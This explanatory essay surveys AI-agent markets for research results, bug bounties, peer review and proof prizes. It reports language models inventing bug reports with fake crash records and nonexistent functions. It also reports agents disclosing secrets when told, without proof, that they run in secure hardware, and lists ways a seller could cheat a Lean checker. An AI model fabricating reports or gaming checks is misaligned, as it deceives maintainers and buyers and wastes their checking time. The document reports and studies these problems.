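An operator can make an AI agent forget what it has read, so the agent, unlike a person, can inspect a result before purchase without keeping it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) describes a simulated market based on this idea, called the Information Bazaar. A buyer gives its agent a question and a budget. The agent posts the question, and sellers' agents reply with full passages, each with a price. The buyer's agent reads the passages, pays for those it wants and forgets the rest. It can ask follow-up questions before writing an answer based only on what it bought.

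The sellers offered passages from 725 research papers on language models, and the buyers had 110 questions, each with a passage known to answer it. In one test, agents chose among that passage and two others. GPT-4 bought only the right passage 17 percentage points more often when it could read the passages than when it saw just their titles. The gain was 18 points for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. In the full market, Llama 2 agents that could read passages before buying also wrote better answers for the same money, as judged by GPT-4. When agents saw only titles, their answers stopped improving after they had spent about $50, with a typical passage costing $10.

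These models are long out of date, and newer ones may not make some of the same mistakes, such as when GPT-3.5 bought two rewordings of the same passage. A more lasting limitation is that the simulation assumed the buyers' agents would forget. The operator controlled those agents, and no buyer tried to keep a copy.

Forgetting also protects short results poorly. Suppose the laboratory tells its agent to buy the result on compound J only if J works. If the agent declines, the laboratory learns that J failed without paying. The agent's decision can reveal one yes-or-no answer, which is a tiny part of a large data set but all of this result. The seller could charge for each inspection, but the buyer would then pay before knowing what it would get.

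### Facts the seller leaves out

An agent that has read an offer may still lack facts that would change the offer's value. A numerical example in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) carries over to compound K. Suppose a company gives K a 10% chance of working in its warehouse. The seller has a successful pilot trial, which would raise that chance to 40%. The seller also knows that the trial took place in unusually dry air, which would lower the chance from 40% to 20%. If the buyer pays $100 for each point by which its forecast appears to improve under the logarithmic rule, the pilot alone looks worth $31, and both facts together look worth only $4. The seller therefore has a reason not to mention the dry air.

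Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the buyer's agent return to the market for information about an offer before it decides. Another seller might offer the fact about the dry air, and the agent could seek advice about that offer too, and so on to a fixed depth. The agent has to remember what it buys. If it learns that legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxin, it needs both facts when it chooses a meal. They prove that no other procedure does better on average, as long as the agent pays for the advice it uses. They have built a server that runs the procedure but report no experiments with it.

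The procedure helps only if someone other than the seller knows about the dry air, which is unlikely for an unpublished trial. The truth may also stay hidden if it takes too many resources to defend. In a related scheme for training AI models, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that a true statement may go unsaid because a misleading objection to it takes few resources to make and the evidence that answers the objection takes many.

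### Bargaining inside secure hardware

A seller needs some assurance that the buyer's agent will forget. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both sides' agents in a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running.

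The seller gives its agent the secret, and the buyer gives its agent a spending limit. The agents discuss the secret freely and bargain over the price. If both accept, the program releases the secret to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either refuses, the program deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth $100,000 with the buyer's investment and $40,000 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the seller keeps it secret and makes $40,000. Inside the hardware, the agents in the model split the extra $60,000 equally, so the buyer pays $70,000 and gains $30,000. The agents may misjudge the price, but the spending limit caps any overpayment and the seller's agent refuses offers that are too low. Stephenson and colleagues find both sides can still gain with fairly large errors, although half of all deals then fall through.

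A seller could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves one statement without revealing anything else. But the buyer may not know which statements to ask the seller to prove. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and is sent an elephant. A proof that compound J fails would also give away the whole result.

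Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets from the hardware itself, for example by measuring how long the processor takes to fetch data from memory. Stephenson and colleagues would split each secret among several providers, so that a thief would need the pieces held by, say, three out of five. They estimate that three providers would have no reason to work together to steal a secret worth less than about $1 billion, assuming a 4.4% chance of being caught and a loss of $7.5 billion each if caught. They admit that both assumptions are somewhat ad hoc. The estimate does not cover break-ins by outsiders, though an outsider would also have to get into three systems.

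Secure hardware also helps only if the agents make use of it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models act as sellers' agents and answer a buyer's question about an invention. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The researchers varied only what they told the agent about its surroundings, and none of the 2,000 runs took place in secure hardware.

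| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is supposedly in secure hardware, but a check fails | 0.09 |

In theory, an agent that knows it is in secure hardware should disclose everything. But a successful attestation check barely raised average disclosure, and the effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 70%. Telling agents without proof that the conversation was secure had a larger average effect than the check, so a dishonest buyer could extract secrets from some agents with a false claim. A seller can reduce both problems by verifying the attestation with ordinary software and then telling its agent how much to disclose.

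### A market for failed experiments

Few failed experiments reach the public record. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) roughly estimates that psychology papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, whereas only about 36% of the studies in one large project replicated. Agents that rely on published work may therefore repeat others' failed experiments, which can be expensive. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost of 24,008 agent runs on METR's RE-Bench problems.

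Tomašev and colleagues propose a registry where agents could find and buy these failures. Each institution would publish a hash of the settings of every experiment it runs, such as the compound, dose and duration. A laboratory planning a trial of compound J would hash its plan in the same way. If the hashes match, the laboratory learns that somebody has run the trial but not how it turned out. It can then put money in escrow to unlock the data. If it pays $1,000 and trusts the result enough to skip its own $4,000 trial, it saves $3,000. The seller's stake discourages the seller from inventing failures or mass-producing them for the fees.

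Hashes match only when the records are identical. The same dose written as 50 milligrams and as 0.05 grams produces unrelated hashes, and so do trials of 14 and 15 days. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that language models could translate records into a standard format, which would fix the difference in units but not the difference in duration.

A rival could also identify hashed trials by guessing. Covering every combination of 1,000 compounds, 20 doses and 10 durations takes only 200,000 hashes, which the rival could compare with those in the registry. If the registry contained only failures, a match would also reveal that the trial failed. Registering every experiment makes a match less revealing, but sellers tend to publish or patent their successes, so a match with an old, unpublished trial would still suggest a failure.

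A company might also falsely report that a promising compound failed, to steer a rival away from it. A stake in proportion to the fee would do little to deter this. Suppose delaying the rival is worth $100,000, and audits expose one in five of these false reports. The company benefits from the delay even if an audit later exposes the lie, so deterring it would take a stake of $500,000 on a result that sells for $1,000. The rival is unlikely to discover the lie itself, because if it believes the result, it will cancel its own trial.

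### Ideas that deserve a second try

Honestly reported failures can mislead buyers too. Suppose a laboratory gives compound J a 30% chance of working, and a trial misses a real effect 20% of the time but never shows an effect that isn't there. After one failed trial, J still has about an 8% chance of working. If a working compound is worth $100,000 to the laboratory, a second trial is worth about $6,300 on average, which is more than its $4,000 cost, so the laboratory should run it. If a working compound is worth only $50,000, the second trial is worth about $3,200, which is less than it costs.

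To judge a result before paying for it, a buyer needs to know how the original trial was run. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore set higher prices for results that come with full records of details such as batch numbers and laboratory conditions. They also expect some results to lose value with age, such as a vaccine study that predates the virus strains now in circulation.

Liu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five RE-Bench tasks, giving one agent a paper-style account of a reference solution and another a package that also described what earlier agents had tried. The agent with the records of earlier attempts made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it chose a good approach after 9 minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to notice the same idea.

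But the agent with the records finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the others, speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, it kept to a design that the records recommended, and the agent without them overtook it by compressing the input. The older Sonnet 4.5 did better with the records on both tasks where they had held back the newer model. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each record with the model that produced it, so that stronger agents can give old failures less weight. Five tasks are too few to show how often records hold an agent back, and these records included partial successes and advice as well as failures.

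### Seeing a claim and knowing that it is true

A buyer can inspect a result and see what the seller claims, but the claim may still be false. Secure hardware protects data whether they are real or invented, and a matching hash proves only that somebody registered a description of the experiment. Proofs and software are easier to check because the buyer's agent can run a proof checker or a test inside the hardware before it pays, whereas for compound K it can only read the seller's files.

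Luo and colleagues' AI auditor was more accurate when it had code and logs to read. Sellers may refuse to hand these over because a rival could copy them. They would have less reason to refuse if the auditor ran on secure hardware that erased the files, and its memory of them, afterwards.

The buyer can also leave its payment in escrow until an independent replication settles the claim. Replicating a failed experiment would cost the $4,000 that the buyer hoped to save. The operator could instead replicate a random 5% of registered failures and spread the cost across all sales, which would add $200 to the price of each failure if each sold once.

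## What happens when results cost less to produce than to check?

Replicating a random sample of claims keeps sellers honest only if checkers can keep up. An AI agent can write a report in minutes that takes a person days to assess, even if the report is true. The clearest record of this problem comes from bug bounties, the rewards software makers offer to anyone who privately reports a security flaw.

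### The curl bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with about 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. In 2019 its maintainers began paying for reports of security flaws through the bounty platform HackerOne. They eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or at least $1,100 each on average.

Checking reports also took the maintainers' time. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reports that a team of seven received three or four reports a week. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

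Before 2025, more than 15% of reports identified a real flaw. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, so the maintainers had to assess over 20 reports to find one flaw, up from six or seven. Language models had invented many of the other reports. One report in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function that did not exist and included a made-up record of a crash.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026. Its maintainers wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

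| Period | Reward | Where reports went | Number of reports | Share confirmed as flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Three or four a week by September | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer | Not reported |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

### Why the invented reports stopped

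The drop in February came after the project had both ended the rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. In his weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to tell whether the drop would last, and that some invented reports had already reached the new inbox. The maintainers were disappointed with GitHub's reporting system, and Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Reports soon passed their old level, so the move to GitHub probably caused much of the February drop, and many people were willing to report flaws without pay.

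Better AI models are the most likely reason that accuracy recovered. In an informal poll reported in Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were also receiving more and better reports. curl's decision to stop paying for reports cannot explain the improvement at the Linux kernel. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports had practically disappeared, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI.

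A reward doesn't always attract invented reports, either. When curl stopped paying bounties, the Ruby, Node and Rails projects still offered them and had not received nearly as many invented reports. Ruby was among the projects in the April poll, so it too received the later surge of accurate reports.

Google's experience suggests that payment still affects the quality of reports. Its bounty for open-source software covers projects such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in these products because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). By contrast, curl received mostly accurate reports when it paid nothing, although reporters to both could use the same AI models.

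The comparison is loose because a bounty program can also reject a real bug as too minor. Google complained in March about both invented and low-impact bugs, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). curl never offered rewards while the newer models were in wide use, so its record cannot show how many bad reports a bounty would attract today.

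### When the reports are accurate

The maintainers had no less work after the invented reports stopped. In May 2026, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 reported about ten a day over one October weekend and the days after it. Accurate reports also take longer to assess than obvious fabrications, as Stenberg notes in the slides.

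The same slides quote an estimate from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to review. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the gap would still be large if each review took only five minutes. If a report costs 9 cents to produce and the bounty is $1,000, it is profitable to submit anything with more than about a one in 11,000 chance of acceptance.

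Many accurate reports describe bugs that hardly matter. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 reports of security flaws. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the confirmed share. Even so, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, and eleven of those bugs were still unfixed two weeks later.

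A buyer who pays only for true claims would pay for many such findings. Reporters also tend to exaggerate how serious a flaw is, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that they almost never understate it. A bounty that pays more for serious flaws therefore needs a checker to judge both whether a reported flaw exists and how serious it is.

Ignoring the reports would also be dangerous. The October 2026 release of curl fixed 22 security flaws, including one that the maintainers rated high severity, only the third with that rating since 2021.

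Duplicate reports also take time to check. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has rewarded readers for finding errors in his books for decades. The first person to find an error gets a credit of $2.56 at a fictional bank (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In November 2026, Knuth stopped examining new reports because AI had helped readers send them faster than he could read them (Knuth, *Moratorium*, 2026). Most of the recent reports repeated errors that others had already reported. Paying only the first finder avoids paying twice for the same error, but somebody still has to read every report to identify the duplicates. Knuth will resume examining reports on a book after he posts an updated list of its known errors.

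### How checkers limit the work

curl's maintainers took July 2026 off from security reports. They used the time to review other work and rest. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) mentions no emergencies or complaints, though it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. In October they began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders could help to assess and fix them. This should also show later reporters what others have already found, but it gives attackers more time to exploit these flaws before a fix is ready.

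Google now directs researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. A working fix is more useful to a buyer than a description of a bug, although someone still has to check that the fix is safe. Google has promised an update on the paused programme in early 2027.

GitHub split its bounty into public and private programmes in July 2026. A private programme normally accepts reports only from invited people, which keeps out most bad reports but also newcomers with real discoveries. Bounty platforms for cryptocurrency software use AI to sort incoming reports. The sorting is more reliable when the AI can run an attack than when it can only read a description of one.

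### A contest with automatic checking

The AI Cyber Challenge shows how a bounty can work when both production and checking are automatic. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software. To score points for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that the organisers' computers could run to trigger it. Repairs earned more points than discoveries, and early submissions earned more than late ones.

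The rules also penalised inaccuracy. If r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its points by

1 − (1 − r)⁴.

DARPA's penalty was lenient towards occasional guesses. A team with one in ten submissions wrong lost almost no points, one with half wrong kept 94% of its points, and one with three-quarters wrong kept 68%. A team with 5% accuracy, the rate for the reports that curl received in 2025, would have kept only 19%. DARPA could be this lenient because each check cost little. If each wrong submission cost a buyer a $4,000 replication, the buyer would need a much steeper penalty.

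The systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, and Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million. The results are good evidence that autonomous systems will produce valid work when automatic tests determine payment. They are weaker evidence about research whose value depends on human judgement. The organisers also did not have to handle unlimited submissions from anonymous accounts.

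### Less checking, less effort on truth

Three recent models of scientific peer review examine what happens when nobody can check everything. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start with the number of claims R that arrive in a period, the cost C of a decisive check, and the checking capacity B. The share of claims that get a proper check is

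q = B / (R × C),

up to a maximum of 1. If 100 claims arrive each month, a check takes 10 hours and checkers have 500 hours, half the claims get one. If AI raises the number of claims to 500, only a tenth do. Evidence that is less decisive has a higher effective cost. A ten-hour check with a decisiveness of one half, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as 20 hours.

Reviewers judge the remaining claims by superficial signs of quality, such as polished writing. Authors therefore divide their effort between making a claim true and making it look good. If e is the share of effort spent on truth, an author's payoff is

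f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e),

where f(e) is the return on truthful work and γ is the return on polish when nobody checks. Suppose the return on an extra unit of truthful work starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 as e rises from 0 to 1, and γ is 1.2. With half the claims checked, authors do best to spend 40% of their effort on truth. With a tenth checked, they do best to spend none.

Review scores may hide this decline. If the error in superficial signs varies as much as quality itself, the model's correlation between scores and quality is 0.89 when reviewers check half the claims and 0.74 when they check a tenth. A journal's scores can therefore seem fairly reliable even when its authors no longer have any reason to work on making their results true.

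The model assumes that an author loses nothing extra when a check exposes a bad claim, so its result is too pessimistic for a market. If a failed check also makes the author lose 11 for each unit of effort spent on polish, full effort on truth earns the most even when reviewers check only a tenth of claims. The same trade-off between stakes and audits applies to sellers, but peer review has no comparable stake.

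### When a costly paper no longer signals quality

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) studies a different problem that can arise even if the number of researchers stays the same. Researchers know how good their work is, but a journal editor can see only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor uses scope to decide how thoroughly reviewers should examine a paper. This works as long as weaker researchers find that imitating an ambitious paper is not worth the effort.

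Suppose ambitious papers get a thorough review and modest ones get a quick review. The thorough review is worth $1,000 more to a weak researcher, but an ambitious paper costs $3,000 more to write, so the researcher will write a modest one. If AI cuts that extra cost to $50, the researcher gains $950 by writing the ambitious paper instead.

The editor could demand still more ambitious papers, but reviewers would then have more to read. Otherwise the editor has to make imitation less attractive by giving ambitious papers less scrutiny and modest ones more. Either way, each hour of review establishes less knowledge. Reviewers in the model are volunteers who give more time when it contributes more to science, so they review less.

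Achim proves that once production is cheap enough, further cost reductions never increase the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it. The decline can stop if the editor ends up treating everyone alike. If the editor could observe quality directly, cheaper production would do no harm. The proof also assumes that AI reduces the cost of writing but not the cost of reviewing.

Some evidence fits this account. Achim cites a study in which, among papers written with AI help, those with more sophisticated writing were less likely to be published. The pattern was the opposite for other papers. Achim also cites industry data in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. That decline is weaker evidence because it began before language models were in wide use. In ecology, the share of invitations that led to a review was already falling between 2003 and 2015.

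People reporting a flaw in curl used to need considerable skill to produce a working demonstration of it. Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". A demonstration therefore reveals less about the reporter's skill, but it is still useful evidence of the flaw because the maintainers can run it. Research buyers can likewise ask sellers for evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false, rather than asking for longer reports.

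### Why a bad situation can persist

In Liu and colleagues' model, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to win acceptance, and reviewers choose whether to assess work carefully or superficially. The table shows an author's average payoff in their example, where an acceptance is worth 1.

| Type of research | All reviewers careful | All reviewers superficial |
|---|---|---|
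| Exploratory | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Designed to win acceptance | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Authors prefer acceptance-oriented work over exploratory work once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers prefer superficial review once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work, because the extra submissions make careful review more burdensome. The field therefore settles into one of two stable states, either exploratory work with careful review or acceptance-oriented work with superficial review. Both can have a 65% acceptance rate, but if an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted paper of the other kind is worth 0.6, the second state produces 40% less value.

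Faster production can end the good state even if reviewing gets no worse. Suppose an author can write two papers aimed at acceptance in the time needed for one exploratory paper. With careful reviewers, the two papers earn 0.70 and the exploratory paper earns 0.45, so authors will switch to writing papers aimed at acceptance.

In the model, a field in the bad state can recover if outside experts carefully assess more than 75% of submissions, or if careful reviewers earn a bonus of more than 0.2. Less may be enough for a field that is already close to the good state. This support can end once authors and reviewers have reason to keep up good practices without it. In one simulation where 80% of both groups had adopted the bad practices, a bonus of 0.3 had to last for 43 units of model time, which do not convert to months or years. Liu and colleagues chose all these values for illustration,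 so the 75% is not a recommended audit rate.

At curl, at Google and in Knuth's case, the checkers limited or stopped new submissions instead of accepting them after superficial checks. None of the three models quite describes this response. It keeps false results out, but it also delays or loses true ones. curl's month off resembles the withdrawal of reviewers in Achim's model, except that the maintainers stopped because they were exhausted, even though the reports had become more accurate.

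### Cheaper checks, fees and prices

All three papers favour making careful checks cheaper or more plentiful. You et al. want AI to run code and look for contradictions between a paper and its evidence, instead of predicting a human reviewer's score. Earlier tests of AI reviewers support this, since an AI auditor was far more accurate when it had code and logs than when it had only the paper. Liu et al. also propose paying people to resolve individual claims after publication, with the same standard of evidence for confirming a claim as for refuting it.

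Achim shows how fees can replace the cost that AI has removed. In the earlier example, a weak researcher gains $950 by imitating an ambitious paper. If a strong researcher gains $3,950 by writing one, the editor can separate the two by charging between $950 and $3,950 more for ambitious papers than for modest ones. A uniform fee would not separate them, because it leaves the difference in payoff between ambitious and modest papers unchanged. It could only discourage some people from submitting. Most journal fees are uniform. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143.

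Bounty programs could instead charge a fee and refund it for valid reports. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless reporter has a 1% chance of being right. Without a fee, each report brings in $10 on average and costs 9 cents. With a refundable $20 fee, the careless reporter loses an average of $19.80 in fees per report, so reporting no longer makes money. A careful reporter who is right half the time loses an average of $10 in fees but still gains $490 overall.

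Stenberg considered such a fee in 2025 and rejected it. He thought it would be hostile for an open project to charge people who wanted to help. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the fee, and managing the money would have created more work. The case for a fee is even weaker now that curl offers no rewards, because a careful reporter would risk $20 with nothing to gain. A refundable fee would also do little to deter accurate but trivial reports unless reporters lost it for those too.

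The buyer could go further and make sellers pay the full cost of checking. Achim finds that if researchers pay for the review time they use, cheaper production increases the total benefit after costs. Take again the careful seller, whose claims have an 80% chance of being true, and the careless seller, whose claims have a 20% chance. Suppose each must pay $4,000 for the replication and receives $10,000 if the claim passes.

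| | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment from the buyer | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of producing the claim | $3,000 | $200 |
| Cost of the replication | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Average profit | $1,000 | −$2,200 |

The careful seller makes the same profit as when the buyer paid for replications and offered $5,000 per successful claim. The buyer still spends $10,000 per true finding but no longer pays to test claims that fail. The careless seller now loses money on every claim, so producing thousands of them increases its losses. The price also gives laboratories, unlike volunteer reviewers, a reason to offer more replications as demand rises.

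This arrangement requires every seller to have $4,000 before it earns anything. The operator would still have to choose the laboratory and check its work because, as Achim notes, paying reviewers by the hour or by the report does not reward care.

Projects that do not want to handle money can ration reports instead. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg wanted a reporting system that could turn away new accounts and limit how often people send reports. In October, curl began limiting each contributor to two code changes awaiting review at a time. Such limits make people choose their best work, but someone with many accounts can evade them.

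## What have prizes and bounties bought in science and mathematics?

People who compete for a prize bear the cost of their own failed attempts. The buyer announces what it wants, pays the first or best seller to deliver it, and owes the others nothing. Deciding who has won can still require anything from a computer check to years of expert work.

### When a prize is the right way to pay

A prize works well when the funder can describe the result it wants and recognise it, but cannot tell who will produce it. A grant pays for work in advance, so the funder has to know who can do it. A patent pays through the price of the invention, which suits inventions whose value the funder cannot judge, but customers then pay monopoly prices for years. Brian Wright compared all three in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) and found that the best choice depends on what the funder and the researchers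 each know.

Opening a contest to more entrants can reduce how much each one spends on the work. Suppose each entrant's chance of winning $100,000 equals its share of total spending. Two equally capable entrants would then spend $25,000 each, ten would spend $9,000 each and a hundred would spend $990 each. Curtis Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) finds the same effect in a tournament where firms pay for each attempt and the best result wins. In Taylor's model, the sponsor does better by limiting the number of firms and charging them to enter. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999), Fullerton and McAfee show that the best number of entrants is two for a large class of contests, and they design an auction to pick the two most capable. *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (Che and Gale, 2003) also finds that two entrants are best, in a contest where each firm names the prize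 it wants for its result and the buyer takes the best combination of quality and price.

These models suit problems that a capable firm can solve by spending enough. When nobody knows which approach will work, extra entrants can help by trying more approaches. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors generally reduced effort, but raised the chance of an exceptional entry on the most uncertain problems. A limit of two entrants would also be hard to enforce in a market where one owner can register fifty agents under different names.

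### Four prizes outside mathematics

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings with at least 10% less error than its own. It released about 100 million ratings and used hidden test data to decide the winner. In the first year, an entry that cut the error by 8.4% won a $50,000 progress prize, and Netflix used two of its methods. In 2009 two teams tied to four decimal places, and the one that had submitted about 20 minutes earlier won. The company's engineers later wrote that they never adopted the winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the work. The test was sound, but most of the prize money went on a last improvement that Netflix did not need.

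The pneumococcal vaccine commitment paid for doses that countries wanted, so it was less exposed to that problem. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to the scheme, which opened in 2009. It paid only for vaccines that met a technical standard and that poor countries requested. Manufacturers promised ten years of supply at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund added a subsidy that roughly doubled that price for early doses. According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The subsidy came to about $2,100 per life saved, on top of the basic price. Two of the vaccines were already far along in development when the scheme opened, so the money probably did more to build factories than to prompt discoveries.

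The ERROR project at the University of Bern pays people to find mistakes in published papers. It began in 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs, enough for about 100 papers at 2,500 francs each. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 that depends on how serious the errors are. Without the fee for checking, reviewers would avoid papers that looked sound. Authors receive a small payment for cooperating and another if the reviewer finds nothing serious. They can refuse to take part, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse, so the error rate the project finds may understate the rate in published work generally.

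The Vesuvius Challenge, which began in 2023, used staged prizes. Its organisers wanted to use X-ray scans to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of 79 AD had turned to charcoal. The main prize of $700,000 required four passages of at least 140 characters each, with no more than 15% of the characters missing, and experts on ancient papyri judged the entries. Because one large prize would have encouraged contestants to keep their methods secret until the end, the organisers also offered smaller prizes along the way, most of which required winners to publish their methods. One contestant noticed a cracked texture where there was ink, and a second used that texture to train a model that found the first word. The second contestant then joined two others to win the main prize by recovering more than 2,000 characters of a text that nobody had read since antiquity. The contest paid out over $1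 million in its first year.

### How a program settles a proof

In mathematics, a program can replace a panel of judges. The seller writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the ones before.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Their checker, Comparator, is meant to withstand a seller who tries to cheat. It compiles the seller's file in an isolated environment and confirms that the theorem, and every definition it depends on, is identical to the operator's own copy. It then checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, because a seller could otherwise declare the result itself an axiom. Finally, it replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, because a file can switch that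 check off while it compiles. The buyer has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment.

With such a checker, the operator can test every submission, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing, so sellers need no stake. A flood of bad submissions uses up only computing time. Human refereeing takes far more work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tested AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. It needed thirty referees for 39 written solutions, with two or three on each. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind trial in which only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", so a buyer would have had to referee about 15 to find a correct one. But the First Proof referees also assessed novelty, exposition and citations, which Comparator cannot do.

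### Is the formal statement the intended one?

Somebody has to translate the problem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation can make a valid proof worthless. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of Erdős problem 124, which the AI system Aristotle solved in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In problem 480, the formal statement had m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0.

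Such mistakes are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public library of formal statements, counts 291 that its contributors have corrected. An AI reviewer may also miss them. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that three wrong statements survived several rounds of an AI's review of its own work in a project to formalise part of statistics. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

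Sometimes the original wording is ambiguous. Erdős Problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several meanings. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. If a bounty had used Erdős's wording, a seller could have claimed it with either the proof or the disproof.

Even a few flawed statements can use up much of a buyer's money, because agents will solve those first. Suppose a buyer offers $5,000 for each of 300 statements, and 15 of them contain a mistake that makes them easy. Agents solve all 15, along with 3% of the other 285, or about nine. The buyer then pays $120,000, including $75,000 for unwanted proofs of the flawed statements.

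The operator can look for these mistakes by running agents on the statements before offering any money. *Formal Conjectures* does this periodically, and corrects a statement when an AI's proof reveals a flaw. The operator could also pay $200 for a report that a statement is wrong, but a seller with a trivial proof would rather collect the $5,000. To prevent that, the operator has to reserve the right to reject a valid proof of a faulty statement, which brings back a human judge and possible disputes.

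Choosing simple subjects also reduces risk. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that conjectures about sequences of whole numbers are less risky because their statements seldom depend on long chains of definitions. A longer proof doesn't make the statement harder to review, so careful review costs little compared with a large prize.

### Erdős's prizes

Erdős offered rewards for hundreds of problems, with larger sums for those he thought harder or more important. Mathematicians claimed only a handful of these rewards in the two decades before 2017, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017). The Combinatorics Foundation now honours the rewards, which range from a few dollars to several thousand. According to its page *Erdős Problems*, the foundation asks for proof that Erdős offered the reward in one of his own publications, and for a solution published in a reputable peer-reviewed journal,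 so a Lean file alone would not qualify. The foundation has no legal duty to pay and can award all, part or none of the sum.

AI has since solved prize problems much faster than people did. One was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and raised that to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. An OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about the answer in May 2026.

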